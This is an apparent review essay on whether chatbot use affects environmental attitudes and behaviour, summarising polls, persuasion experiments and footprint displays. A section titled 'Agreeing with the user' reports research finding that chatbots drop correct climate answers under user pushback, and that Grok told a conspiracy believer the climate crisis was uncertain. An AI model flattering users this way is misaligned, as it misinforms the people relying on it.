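People can also oppose AI infrastructure and still use AI. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults in which 73% used AI at least once a month and 62% opposed building more data centers in the United States. Even if everyone who never or rarely used AI opposed the data centers, about 36% of adults would both use AI at least monthly and oppose them. Some may object because of electricity bills, so opposition isn't a clean measure of environmental concern.

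### The gap between values and action

People who value the environment often don't act on it, which psychologists call the value-action gap. In *Knowing but not acting*, a student project at the London School of Economics, Parekh, Farook and colleagues looked for this gap by interviewing 26 university students in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands.

Twelve of the students were strongly concerned about climate change, and nine of those said AI's environmental cost had already influenced how they used it. This is the best evidence that concerned people use AI less, but it is self-reported. After reading a short text about AI's environmental impact, three of the twelve said they would cut down further. The others may have felt they had already done what they could.

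Students who were willing to use AI less would mostly cut personal uses, such as planning a trip, asking for advice or looking something up. They were much less willing to give it up for coursework. Some felt that other students' use of AI had raised the standard they had to meet, and others relied on it to cope with their workload. If they followed through, they would give up mostly short questions and keep uses such as summarising readings and writing code, which often take far more electricity.

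Sixteen of the 26 said that governments and institutions should bear the main responsibility for limiting climate change. One student thought it "wouldn't matter" if they stopped using AI, and another said they regularly ate meat, which they thought was worse. Parekh and colleagues treat this belief as a barrier to changing behaviour. Rai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results, that heavy users ease their discomfort about the harm AI does by telling themselves their share is too small to matter.

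That is close to the truth for someone who only types questions, and by Masley's estimates the student who ate meat had the comparison right. Parekh and colleagues also repeat the claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search, which matches the old estimate of 3 Wh. To tell an excuse from an accurate judgement, researchers would have to ask people how much they use chatbots and how large they think the environmental impact is, and neither study did this in enough detail.

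The gap appears among academics as well as students. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Environmental researchers know the impact of AI* that academics increasingly use AI in their research even though they know about its footprint.

### Public concern, and why age matters

Concern about AI's environmental cost has grown quickly in the United States. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), a poll run with EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 41% of adults were very or extremely concerned about it. Fewer were that concerned about cryptocurrencies, meat production or air travel. According to EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026), the share for AI rose to 53% in the next poll, and AI was the only one of these industries for which concern rose significantly. Flying and eating meat nevertheless have a much larger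 environmental impact than light chatbot use.

These polls don't report concern by how much people use AI, so age is the nearest substitute, since younger people use chatbots more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Young Americans have also become more worried about AI's environmental impact. In the 2025 poll, 38% were very or extremely concerned, slightly below the figure for all adults. In 2026, 60% were, well above that year's figure for all adults.

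Young people were almost certainly the heavier users in both years. So a pollster who compared heavy and light users might have found the heavy users a little less worried in 2025 and a little more worried in 2026, just because more of them were young.

An example with invented figures for chatbot use shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a fifth of adults are young, that 60% of them are worried compared with 51% of older people, and that 40% of young people and 20% of older people use a chatbot daily. If use has no effect on worry within either age group, 54% of daily users will be worried, compared with 52% of everyone else. Age alone would produce a gap of less than two percentage points, or a correlation of about 0.01, which is far weaker than the links in the Kyungdong survey.

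Political party could matter more if it is also related to AI use. In a January 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), half of Democrats said that data centers were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 31% of Republicans. News coverage could have a similar effect. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* reports from the same survey that 63% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for the environment, a larger share than among those who had heard a little. People can learn about data centers from the news without using a chatbot, and those who already dislike data centers may read more about them.

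### Why a single survey can't show change

All these surveys and polls measured people's views at one moment. If heavy users are more aware of AI's footprint, the surveys can't show whether the use or the awareness came first, or whether something else, such as a computing course, led to both. Comparing one year's poll with the next shows how public opinion has changed, but not whether the people who started using AI are the ones who became more worried.

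Surveys of students are also limited because students at one university are about the same age and have read much of the same news. Nearly all of them use AI, so there are few non-users for comparison. Students may also give answers that make them look good. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that people in interviews tend to say what sounds acceptable, and both "I've cut down" and "I feel responsible" sound acceptable.

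A panel study would be better, because it asks the same people the same questions at intervals. Researchers could take people who started with similar attitudes and check whether those who went on to use AI more had changed differently from those who didn't. This would show which change came first, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since something else, such as a new job at a technology company, could change both a person's AI use and their attitudes.

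No known panel study follows chatbot users' general environmental attitudes. Rai and colleagues say they plan to do longitudinal research. *GPTFootprint* (2025) asked nine people how much they cared about the environment before and after a trial, but it was testing a tool to raise awareness of chatbots' environmental footprint, and nine people are too few to show a general change.

Pohlmann, Boomgaarden and colleagues describe the most promising survey on the subject in *Towards Sustainable AI*. They planned to question a representative sample of German adults once, in May 2026, about their environmental awareness and their intention to use AI. They also planned to record age, gender, education and knowledge of AI, so they could check some of the other explanations for any link between the two. Because it would question people only once, the survey could show whether environmentally aware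 Germans are less inclined to use AI, but not whether using AI had changed their views.

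## Does talking to a chatbot change environmental attitudes or behaviour?

Chatbots that researchers designed to persuade can make people's environmental attitudes and intentions slightly greener, at least for a while. In the two experiments that compared an ordinary text chatbot with no conversation, the chatbot made no measurable difference. Only one experiment recorded a decision that cost people real money, and the AI-written letters it tested had no detectable effect on that decision.

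Unlike surveys of users, these experiments can show whether talking to a chatbot caused a change. Researchers decide at random who talks to one, so the groups should start out alike, and a difference afterwards probably comes from the conversation.

### Asking a chatbot what to do about the climate

The experiment closest to everyday use is by Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*. They recruited 1,201 Americans whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about climate change. People this worried still often misjudge which actions cut emissions most, and the team wanted to know whether a chatbot could correct them. They divided the participants at random into four groups of about 300:

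- **Personalised chatbot:** OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a list of climate actions and their impact, and the participant's answers to questions about their home, car and views. It avoided suggesting a heat pump to someone who rented, for example.
- **Ordinary chatbot:** the same model with no extra knowledge, only an instruction about formatting.
- **Web search:** Google results without the AI summary. Participants had to open at least five links.
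- **No intervention.**

The chatbot users had to reply at least five times, and their conversations lasted about six minutes on average. Everyone then ranked 14 actions by how much they reduce a person's emissions, and said how likely they were to take each one. The table leaves out actions that a participant had already taken or couldn't take.

| Group | Average error in the ranking | Intention to take high-impact actions (1 to 5) |
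|---|---|---|
| Personalised chatbot | 4.01 places | 3.56 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 places | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 places | 3.36 |
| No intervention | 4.26 places | 3.40 |

The personalised chatbot group ranked the actions better than the ordinary chatbot group and the group with no intervention, but not significantly better than the web search group. It also had stronger intentions than the web search group, but the difference in intentions between it and the group with no intervention narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

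These effects are small. Psychologists often express a difference as *d*, the number of standard deviations between two averages, and call 0.2 small. Compared with no intervention, the personalised chatbot had a *d* of 0.23 for the ranking and 0.18 for intentions. Someone who ordered the 14 actions at random would put each one 4.64 places off on average, so the best group did only about 14% better than chance. When participants rated each action's effect as small, moderate or large, the groups didn't differ.

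The ordinary chatbot made almost no difference. Its users were 0.03 places better at ranking than people who had no conversation, and scored 0.03 points higher on intentions. Remshard and colleagues still conclude that it raised intentions, apparently because its users didn't differ significantly from the personalised group. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal, and the ordinary chatbot group's intentions score (3.43) was much closer to that of people who had no conversation (3.40) than to the personalised group's (3.56). With 300 people in each group, the ordinary chatbot's true effect on intentions could be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.17 points, so a small benefit is possible, but the experiment doesn't show one.

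Better knowledge didn't explain the stronger intentions in the personalised group, so something else about the conversation must have made people more willing to act. The chatbot didn't raise support for climate policies, perhaps because that already averaged 85 out of 100. The team can't tell whether the personal details or the list of actions strengthened people's intentions, since one chatbot had both. Nobody checked later whether the intentions lasted.

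### A text chatbot and a talking whale

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, compared typing to a chatbot with talking to an animated character. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups of about 95. Four groups spoke with an AI that had a face and a voice: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The fifth typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. All five AIs were given the same facts about packaging, and each conversation lasted at least five minutes.

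Before and after, participants chose one product from each of four pairs, such as two shampoos, one with less packaging. The products in each pair cost the same, and participants didn't buy or receive anything. They also answered questions about their environmental attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7. The "difference" columns below compare each group with the one that had no conversation and adjust for starting scores and personal characteristics, so they don't equal a simple subtraction.

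| Group | Change in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Difference | Change in attitudes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | +0.57 | | +0.27 | |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.94 | +0.40 | +0.29 | +0.06 |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | +0.48 | +0.34 | +0.14 |
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | +0.49 | +0.61 | +0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | +0.61 | +0.52 | +0.22 |

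All four characters led people to choose more products with less packaging, while the text chatbot had no effect. The unnamed woman and the text chatbot had the same facts and a similarly neutral personality, so the information can't explain the gap. The difference must have come from the face, the voice or the act of speaking, which the experiment can't separate. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the whale changed attitudes.

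However, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found that none of the AIs made people more willing to share climate information or donate part of their bonus. Some participants said they would choose refillable products in the following week, but no group planned to eat less meat or drive less, changes that would usually save far more carbon than choosing a smaller shampoo bottle.

About two months later, 287 of the participants came back. The whale group still chose 0.66 more low-packaging products than the group with no conversation. None of the other AI groups differed significantly from the no-conversation group, and the text chatbot's effect was still about zero (−0.05). No group had greener attitudes. The evidence that the whale's effect lasted is weakened because the researchers had offered participants a second conversation in between, and because the whale didn't significantly outperform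 the average of the other characters.

The group that had no conversation also chose more low-packaging products the second time, by 0.57, perhaps because the questions had made them notice the packaging. Researchers who ask people the same questions before and after a message could mistake this kind of change for an effect of the message unless they include a group that gets no message.

### Reading texts from ChatGPT

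This risk applies to the Spanish experiments by Rodriguez-Sanchez, Sancho-Esper and colleagues in *Generative AI as a source of information on environmental Problems*. In the first, 123 university students answered questions about water scarcity, spent a few minutes on a spot-the-difference puzzle, read a short paragraph about water scarcity in Spain and answered the questions again. Everyone read the same paragraph, but half saw it as an answer from ChatGPT and half as an article in an invented newspaper.

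On seven-point scales, awareness of the consequences rose from 5.26 to 5.84, the sense of moral obligation from 4.60 to 5.05, and concern about the problem from 5.53 to 5.83. The gains were about the same for both sources, and students found ChatGPT and the newspaper about equally credible. Every student read the paragraph, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed without it. The 0.30-point rise in concern is about as large as the 0.27-point rise in attitudes among people in the whale experiment who had no conversation. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but repeated questioning could explain part of the Spanish gains, with the rest due to the message, regardless of its source.

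In the second Spanish experiment, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues gave 241 people aged 18 to 27 one of two versions of a ChatGPT text, with no newspaper group for comparison. The alarming version put Spain's reservoirs at 10% of capacity and the milder one at 50%, so at least one group read a false figure. People who saw the problem as more serious found the text more useful, and those who found it useful gave more pro-environmental answers afterwards. But ratings of how serious the problem was did not differ significantly between the two versions (5.50 and 5.18). The team therefore based its main analysis on participants' own ratings, which means the result is a correlation and doesn't show that the text had an effect. The link between perceived seriousness and usefulness was stronger for people who felt closer to the problem and for those less keen on new technology.

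Neither experiment involved a conversation. Students who read a paragraph attributed to ChatGPT couldn't ask it questions, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of using a chatbot.

### Letters from the future

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write to people to try to make them care more about climate change. American parents with a child aged 15 or under read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read a factual report, some a letter from a stranger in 2050, and some a letter from their own child as an adult, using the child's real name, age and location.

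The parents then rated a package of climate policies from 1 to 7 and chose whether to keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity. Compared with the report, the stranger's letter lowered policy support by 0.01 points and the child's letter by 0.05. The letters raised the share of parents who donated by three and four percentage points, but neither increase was significant. The margins of error run from a two-point fall to a rise of about ten points, so a modest effect on donations is still possible.

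The letters did increase empathy with people living in 2050, by more than half a point. They also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Parents with more empathy supported climate policies more, as did parents who thought the good future was likely. The two changes may therefore have cancelled each other out, although this explanation came from exploratory analysis after the main result.

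A weakness of the study is that, of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the team kept only the 1,654 who opened both versions of the future. That left 659 in the report group and 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups started out about equal in size, roughly 80% of the parents given the report opened both versions, compared with about 60% of those given letters. The remaining letter readers were probably the more interested ones, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were, but the team still found no effect on policy support or donations.

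### A course taught through ChatGPT

A single conversation may be too short to change much. Hsieh, Maritz and Shieh (2026), in *Smart sustainability*, followed 257 undergraduates through a 14-week course on green buildings. Half studied with a custom version of ChatGPT that was available at any time and could answer only from the course documents. The other half covered the same material in ordinary classes. The researchers assigned students by existing class section rather than individually.

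Hsieh and colleagues measured social norms (what students thought people around them did and approved of) and nature relatedness (how connected students felt to the natural world). Both groups made very large gains of 0.6 to 0.9 points on five-point scales, or 0.90 to 1.41 standard deviations. After adjustment for starting scores, the students who used ChatGPT gained only 0.03 to 0.05 points more than the others. The results were two to five times as probable if the teaching method made no difference as if it did, which is weak to moderate evidence that it made no difference.

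The size of the gains is also doubtful, because every group took the course. One of the largest gains was on a scale that covers physical contact with nature and comfort in it, even though nobody went outdoors for the course. Some students may have learned which answers the course favoured. The chatbot could only talk about green buildings, so using it was very different from everyday chatbot use.

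### Arguing with climate sceptics

People who already doubted climate change seem to have changed their minds most clearly. Remshard and colleagues describe two experiments with such people. Czarnek and colleagues found that talking to ChatGPT reduced people's specific doubts, compared with talking to it about something unrelated, and that about 36% of the effect remained after a month. Hornsey and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a press release about a climate science report. The conversations reduced general scepticism, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. Scimex's press notice about this Australian study, *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, calls the changes small and inconsistent.

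In most such experiments, the AI leads the conversation following a fixed plan, and researchers ask participants about their beliefs just before and just after. Participants can guess what the researchers hope to find. Outside the laboratory, the user usually starts the conversation and can end it at any time. Personalising the message can also make it less effective. In a study by Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, cited by Remshard and colleagues, a personalised chatbot left people with weaker environmental intentions than a fixed message did.

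Sceptics may also be the least inclined to believe a chatbot. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. How credible people found the claims and answers depended mainly on their own characteristics, with higher ratings from those who already accepted the scientific consensus, followed the subject closely, knew ChatGPT well or were younger. Answers that cited authorities were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes, and people found positive, detailed answers more credible. These are correlations, so they don't show that the answers changed anyone's mind.

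### The experiments side by side

The table leaves out the experiments on sceptics and the second Spanish experiment. Each result is the difference between the AI group and its comparison group.

| Source | AI and participants | Compared with | Result | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remshard and colleagues | Personalised chatbot, worried Americans | No intervention | Intentions +0.16 on a 5-point scale | None |
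| Remshard and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot, worried Americans | No intervention | Intentions +0.03 | None |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Text chatbot, American adults | No conversation | No effect on product choices or attitudes | No effect after two months |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Talking characters, American adults | No conversation | +0.40 to +0.61 product choices out of 4 | Only the whale's effect still significant |
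| Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues | Text under ChatGPT's name, Spanish students | Same text in a newspaper | No difference | None |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | AI-written letters, American parents | Factual report | No detectable effect on policy support or donations | None |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Course through ChatGPT, undergraduates | Same course in class | +0.03 to +0.05 on 5-point scales | None after the course |

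### What chatbots advise on their own

In everyday use, chatbots aren't instructed to promote green behaviour, so any influence would come from their ordinary advice about cars, heating, food or politics. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of that advice. Researchers put each of more than 7,500 questions to at least six of 11 models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts. When the question was whether to go ahead with a plan, the models' answers were yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. Psychologists call this preference for the existing state of things status quo bias.

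DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times as likely to recommend the status quo as a change. This probably describes part of the same research as the 70% and 34% figures, and the two results are compatible. Suppose the researchers gave a model each choice twice, with a different option already in place each time. If the model recommended the existing option both times in 41.5% of cases and the new option both times in 5.5%, the ratio would be 7.5 and the gap 36 percentage points, the same as between 70% and 34%. In the remaining 53% of cases, the model would have recommended the same option both times.

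The bias seems to depend on the subject. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that it was clear for policies but not for advice on recipes or home heating. Car advice reflected where the user lived, so a Norwegian was more likely than a Canadian to be recommended an electric car. But in nearly every place, the models recommended electric cars less often than people there were already buying them. Seth Wynes, one of the Waterloo researchers, suggests asking a chatbot to argue for doing something new.

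A model that favours existing policies doesn't necessarily favour polluting ones, since it would also advise a government to keep a carbon tax it already has. Such advice slows changes that would raise emissions as well as those that would cut them, and it harms the climate mainly because most countries still rely heavily on fossil fuels.

Models can also give quite green answers to questions about values. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) put questions from environmental surveys to 31 models and compared their answers with those of Germans. Many models expressed more concern than the average German and recommended actions that would save a lot of carbon. A model can apparently express strong concern for the environment and still advise against a new policy, as many people do. Research described in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*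 found that earlier chatbots were similarly cautious. They tended to suggest gradual measures such as public education and rarely mentioned environmental justice or limits to economic growth.

All these researchers studied what models write, not what people do after reading it. A cautious answer about a carbon tax matters only if someone with influence over the tax asks for it and follows it. The Waterloo researchers plan to study whether people rely on AI when they buy things, which would be a more direct test of its effect on behaviour.

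### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. A report by UNESCO and University College London, presented at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, tested this on climate facts. According to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026), the models answered about 90% of climate questions correctly in English but quickly gave in when the user disagreed, which BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) also describes. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, quotes the report's warning about AI's "limitations as a trustworthy broker of climate information to the public".

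The Kunkel study found the same tendency in opinions. When the researchers told a model a user's ideology, its environmental answers moved toward that ideology. A test reposted by the AI Incident Database compared several chatbots' answers to a user with conventional views and a user who believed in conspiracies. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, changed its answers most, and suggested to the conspiracy believer that the climate crisis was uncertain. ChatGPT named some well-known spreaders of climate disinformation but warned that scientists disputed their claims. Meta AI gave both users similar information.

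Sycophancy makes it risky to apply the experiments with sceptics to everyday conversations, because the chatbots in those experiments had instructions to argue for climate science. An ordinary chatbot might start with the correct answer and then back down, leaving the sceptic more confident than before. A worried user could have their worry reinforced. If so, routine use would tend to keep people's attitudes where they were or push them further apart, and an average across all users could hide the changes in both groups. This is only a possibility, because the tests of sycophancy used scripted prompts and no experiment has followed real sceptics through unscripted conversations.

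### From intentions to behaviour

Most of these experiments measured beliefs or plans rather than behaviour. Remshard and colleagues asked about intentions because few people install a heat pump in any given month and a change of diet takes a long time to show. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found that people who planned to save energy or eat less meat were more likely to report doing so two months later. But these were self-reports, and the link was no stronger for those who had talked to an AI. The 50-cent donation was the only observed decision involving real money, and none of the researchers recorded anyone's electricity use, travel or shopping.

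Even a tiny effect on behaviour could matter more than the chatbot's own footprint. A ten-turn conversation emits only 1 to 2 g of carbon at the US average, while skipping one flight to Europe saves about 2.8 tonnes by Masley's figures. If one conversation in a million persuaded someone to skip such a flight, the saving would outweigh the emissions from powering all million conversations. Bad advice could do as much harm, for example if it led one user in a million to buy a petrol car instead of an electric one. An experiment with 300 people in each group could not detect an effect that rare.

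The effect of routine use is even harder to test. In all these experiments, the researchers chose the environment as the subject, and most participants had a single session of a few minutes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails and plan meals may never ask it about the climate. To find out whether such use changes attitudes or behaviour, researchers would have to give some people a chatbot and keep others from using one for several months, then compare their electricity bills, journeys, purchases and questionnaire answers.

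## Does seeing AI's footprint change what people do?

An energy label on a chatbot menu can lead many people to pick a more efficient model, at least in a short experiment. There is much weaker evidence that footprint displays make people use chatbots less. No known study has checked whether these displays change people's other behavior.

Eco-feedback means showing people the environmental impact of an activity while they do it. Designers have used it for years to help people save fuel, water and household electricity, and a few research teams have now tried it with chatbots.

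### An energy label on the model menu

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 British adults to choose between two language models before using one for a short task. Both models had the same invented name, Gregale, but one had five stars out of five for performance and the other had three. A randomly chosen 173 people also saw an A-to-G energy label for each model, like those on European fridges. The five-star model was rated F and the three-star model B. The other 192 people saw only the stars.

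Nine people (4.7%) picked the efficient three-star model without the label, compared with 68 (39.3%) with it, so the share rose about eightfold. Six in ten people who saw the label still chose the model rated F. Klesel and Messer report the effect as an odds ratio of 12.89. This is larger than eight because odds compare the number of people who chose the model with the number who didn't (9 to 183 without the label, 68 to 105 with it).

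The effect is large partly because the menu left out speed and price, so people who saw only stars had no reason to choose the worse model. On a real menu, small models also tend to be faster or cheaper, so some people would choose them anyway and a label would have less effect. Participants also gave up little by choosing the worse model, since they were doing a ten-minute task for £1. Effects on household bills are usually much smaller. Klesel and Messer cite research in which people who were told how their energy use compared with their neighbours' cut it by about 2%.

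The label worked better on people with greener attitudes. Among those who didn't see it, attitudes had no detectable link with the choice, but only nine of them chose the efficient model, so a link would have been hard to detect. This pattern may mean that people who care about the environment act on that concern once they have the information. It could also reflect the timing of the questions, because Klesel and Messer asked about attitudes after the task, and people who had just picked the green option may have described themselves as greener than they would have before it.

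### The same model with lower marks

Both menu options led to the same model, GPT-4o mini, but participants didn't know this. Klesel and Messer could therefore see whether people who thought they had the weaker model would judge it more harshly. Among participants who saw the label, median satisfaction was 5.33 for those who chose the B-rated model and 6.00 for those who chose the F-rated one. The quality scores were 5.00 and 5.33, respectively.

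Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expected a worse model experienced one. That is plausible, but participants chose their own model, and those who chose the efficient one may have been less keen on AI or rated more harshly. To test the explanation, researchers would have to assign the "efficient" model at random.

If the effect is real, it makes labels harder to use, because someone who thinks the efficient model is worse may go back to the large one or ask both. Klesel and Messer suggest mentioning advantages such as speed next to the energy rating, making the small model the default, or having the software pick the smallest model that can do the job.

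### When the greener option is slower

*When LLMs Slow Down* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different trade-off, offering people the same answers with lower emissions if they were willing to wait. The Georgia Tech and Cornell Tech team built a chatbot with a default setting and five "eco modes", and 89 computer science students tried it during an ethics course. The screen showed each answer's response time, estimated emissions and carbon saved, along with comparisons such as kilometres driven.

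The students preferred the mildest eco mode to the default in about 45% of cases, and the slowest in under 5%. Average satisfaction fell from 3.64 out of 5 in the first mode to 2.06 in the fifth, and some long answers took more than four minutes. Nearly two-thirds of the students said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

In the mildest mode, students with strong environmental norms were far more likely to prefer the greener option, but the estimate is very imprecise, and their odds could be anywhere from 3 to 841 times those of students with weak norms. The difference faded as the delays grew. Students who said they had noticed the carbon savings were also more likely to choose an eco mode. However, every student saw the same carbon display, so the experiment shows how much delay they would tolerate, not whether the display influenced them.

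Under the settings Kim and colleagues list, the popular mode would save only about a quarter of the carbon. It processes two requests at a time instead of one, but each token takes 1.89 times as long, so each request uses only about 5% less chip time. The rest of the saving comes from sending the request to a cleaner grid (295 g of carbon per kWh instead of 380 g). The second mode processes eight requests at a time on half as many chips and would save roughly 80%, but each token takes 3.75 times as long, and the odds that a student preferred it were about 70% lower than for the first.

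Commercial chatbots already process many requests together, so much of this saving happens without users choosing it. The students' reaction is still useful to companies because it suggests that even people who have just been told about the carbon emissions will accept only a short extra wait.

### A running total beside the chat

*GPTFootprint* describes a browser extension that gives more persistent feedback than the menu label, which appeared once. The researchers tested it on nine students who already used ChatGPT. A panel beside the chat converted their use into cups of water and hours of running a light bulb. After every seven queries, a pop-up showed the total so far and suggested a break.

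The students sent 113 queries in the week before the trial and 134 during it. Four sent fewer, four sent more and one sent the same number:

| Student | Queries in the week before | Queries during the trial | Care for the environment before (1 to 5) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 42 | 51 | 4 | 5 |
| P2 | 34 | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| P3 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| P4 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| P5 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
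| P6 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| P7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| P8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| P9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

One student accounts for 15 of the 21 extra queries and said they had "necessary writing" to do that week. Another student had been applying for jobs. Without a comparison group, a week of deadlines could hide an effect of the panel or be mistaken for one.

The nine students' average care for the environment rose from 4.0 to 4.1, equivalent to one person raising their score by one point. Their concern about the impact of their own queries rose more, from 3.0 to about 3.6, with four students giving a higher score afterwards and nobody a lower one. So the panel may have made students think more about ChatGPT without changing how they felt about the environment in general. Several described guilt or shock, and one wrote that "desperation and need will still make me continue using it".

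The extension also gave each student an "Eco Score", which the researchers added because people testing an earlier version had felt guilty and stressed without changing their habits. The score dropped by 13 points for a query sent less than a minute after the last one, and by 7 if more than an hour had passed. The researchers wanted to discourage students from relying only on ChatGPT. The rule is backwards for saving energy, because quick follow-ups are the most likely to reuse cached tokens.

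Patkar and colleagues tested a chatbot that gave people an easier way to save energy than not using it. It showed energy estimates and let users switch between energy-efficient, balanced and performance modes, which ran a very small, a small and a large model respectively. Over five days, 11 people sent 278 prompts, 56% of them in the efficient mode. They didn't write shorter prompts. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts were sent in performance mode, but these accounted for about 89% of the estimated energy. Three heavy users accounted for 77% of the estimated energy.

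Patkar and colleagues estimate that the group used 165 Wh, 47% less than the 309 Wh it would have used if every prompt had gone to the large model. But at the team's own rates, the same prompts would have used only about 42 Wh if everyone had stayed in balanced mode, so the group used nearly four times as much as that. The study had no control group without the switch and energy figures, so nobody can tell which baseline is right.

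The main advantage of the experiment in *From Awareness to Action?* (Andersen, Herklotz and colleagues, 2026) is its comparison group. On an AI learning platform, one group of students saw the resources they were using in real time and the other didn't. The group with feedback had lower emissions and used fewer tokens per prompt. This is the best evidence so far that a display can change how people use a chatbot after they have opened it. However, Andersen and colleagues claim only that feedback influenced "selected measures" of use, and fewer tokens per prompt would save less if students sent more prompts to get the same work done.

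Repeated feedback may work better than a single label. *Recurrent carbon labels induce bipartisan effects*, which isn't about AI, reports that people made fewer high-carbon choices with recurring labels than with one-off labels. How well people remembered the emissions didn't explain the difference, so the repeated labels probably worked by reminding people of the climate. The effect of repetition can also wear off, and some of the students who tested the ChatGPT panel said they had become desensitised to it.

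### When the displayed numbers are too high

The ChatGPT panel in *GPTFootprint* counted 2.9 Wh and 16.9 mL of water for every query. The energy figure is the 2023 estimate, which assumed unusually long answers. Kim and colleagues calculated that their mildest eco mode saved about 12 g of carbon per query. Both sets of numbers are far above current estimates for an ordinary prompt:

| Figure used in the study | Value | Current estimates for an ordinary text prompt | Overstatement |
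|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per query, *GPTFootprint* | 2.9 Wh | 0.24 to 0.6 Wh | 5 to 12 times |
| Water per query, *GPTFootprint* | 16.9 mL | 0.8 to 1.3 mL, with power stations | 13 to 21 times |
| Carbon saved per query, Kim and colleagues | 12 g | 0.09 to 0.28 g for the whole prompt | At least 43 times |

If the mildest mode cuts emissions by about a quarter, a saving of 12 g implies that an ordinary answer emits around 45 g, which corresponds to nearly 120 Wh at the carbon intensity Kim and colleagues use. The number is so high because they simulated a server that gives four chips to one person at a time. They acknowledge that real data centers work differently and warn against overstating exact savings. They also calculate a yearly saving of 14.6 kg per user, based on 1,217 queries. At Masley's 0.27 g per prompt, those queries would emit about 0.33 kg in total, so a saving of 14.6 kg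 would be impossible.

Students who believed the inflated figure of 2.9 Wh per query still sent more queries, so an accurate figure would probably have discouraged them even less. Three of them already thought their own use was too small to matter.

When people do react, an inflated display can produce the wrong reaction. One student in the *GPTFootprint* trial wrote that the water use shown was more than they regularly drink. The student's 29 queries that week would have used about half a litre even at the panel's rate, and two or three tablespoons at current estimates. People who cut back because of an inflated figure may stop trusting such displays when they learn the real one, or they may give up short questions but keep making videos.

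The people Patkar and colleagues surveyed had more accurate expectations than the headline result suggests. Asked how a ChatGPT query compares with a Google search, 48% said it uses five times as much energy and 33% said ten times. By the team's figures, it uses 7.5 to 10 times as much (0.30 to 0.40 Wh against 0.04 Wh). The team also asked how many prompts use as much energy as a full phone charge. None of the options matched its answer of 30 to 40, but nearly half the respondents chose one of the two closest, 20 or 50. An accurate display of AI's energy use might therefore not surprise such people.

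A letter grade like the one Klesel and Messer used avoids false precision but doesn't show how large the differences are. A fridge rated F can waste many kilowatt-hours a year, while the gap between two chatbots on a short question is a fraction of a watt-hour. Klesel and Messer expect the label to work less well on people who have heard that their own impact is negligible. Nobody has tested this by showing some people an accurate figure and others an inflated one.

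### Good news and bad news about AI

People also learn about AI's footprint from the news. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effect of such messages on 2,142 Americans. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use and emissions in buildings, and two read that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. Within each pair, one group's text cited a scientist and the other's cited a news article. A fifth group read nothing. The source made almost no difference.

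All answers in the table are on scales from −100 to 100, and each number is the difference from the group that read nothing.

| Outcome | Good news about AI | Bad news about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Expected chatbot use over the next six months | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1 (not significant) |
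| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI in heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

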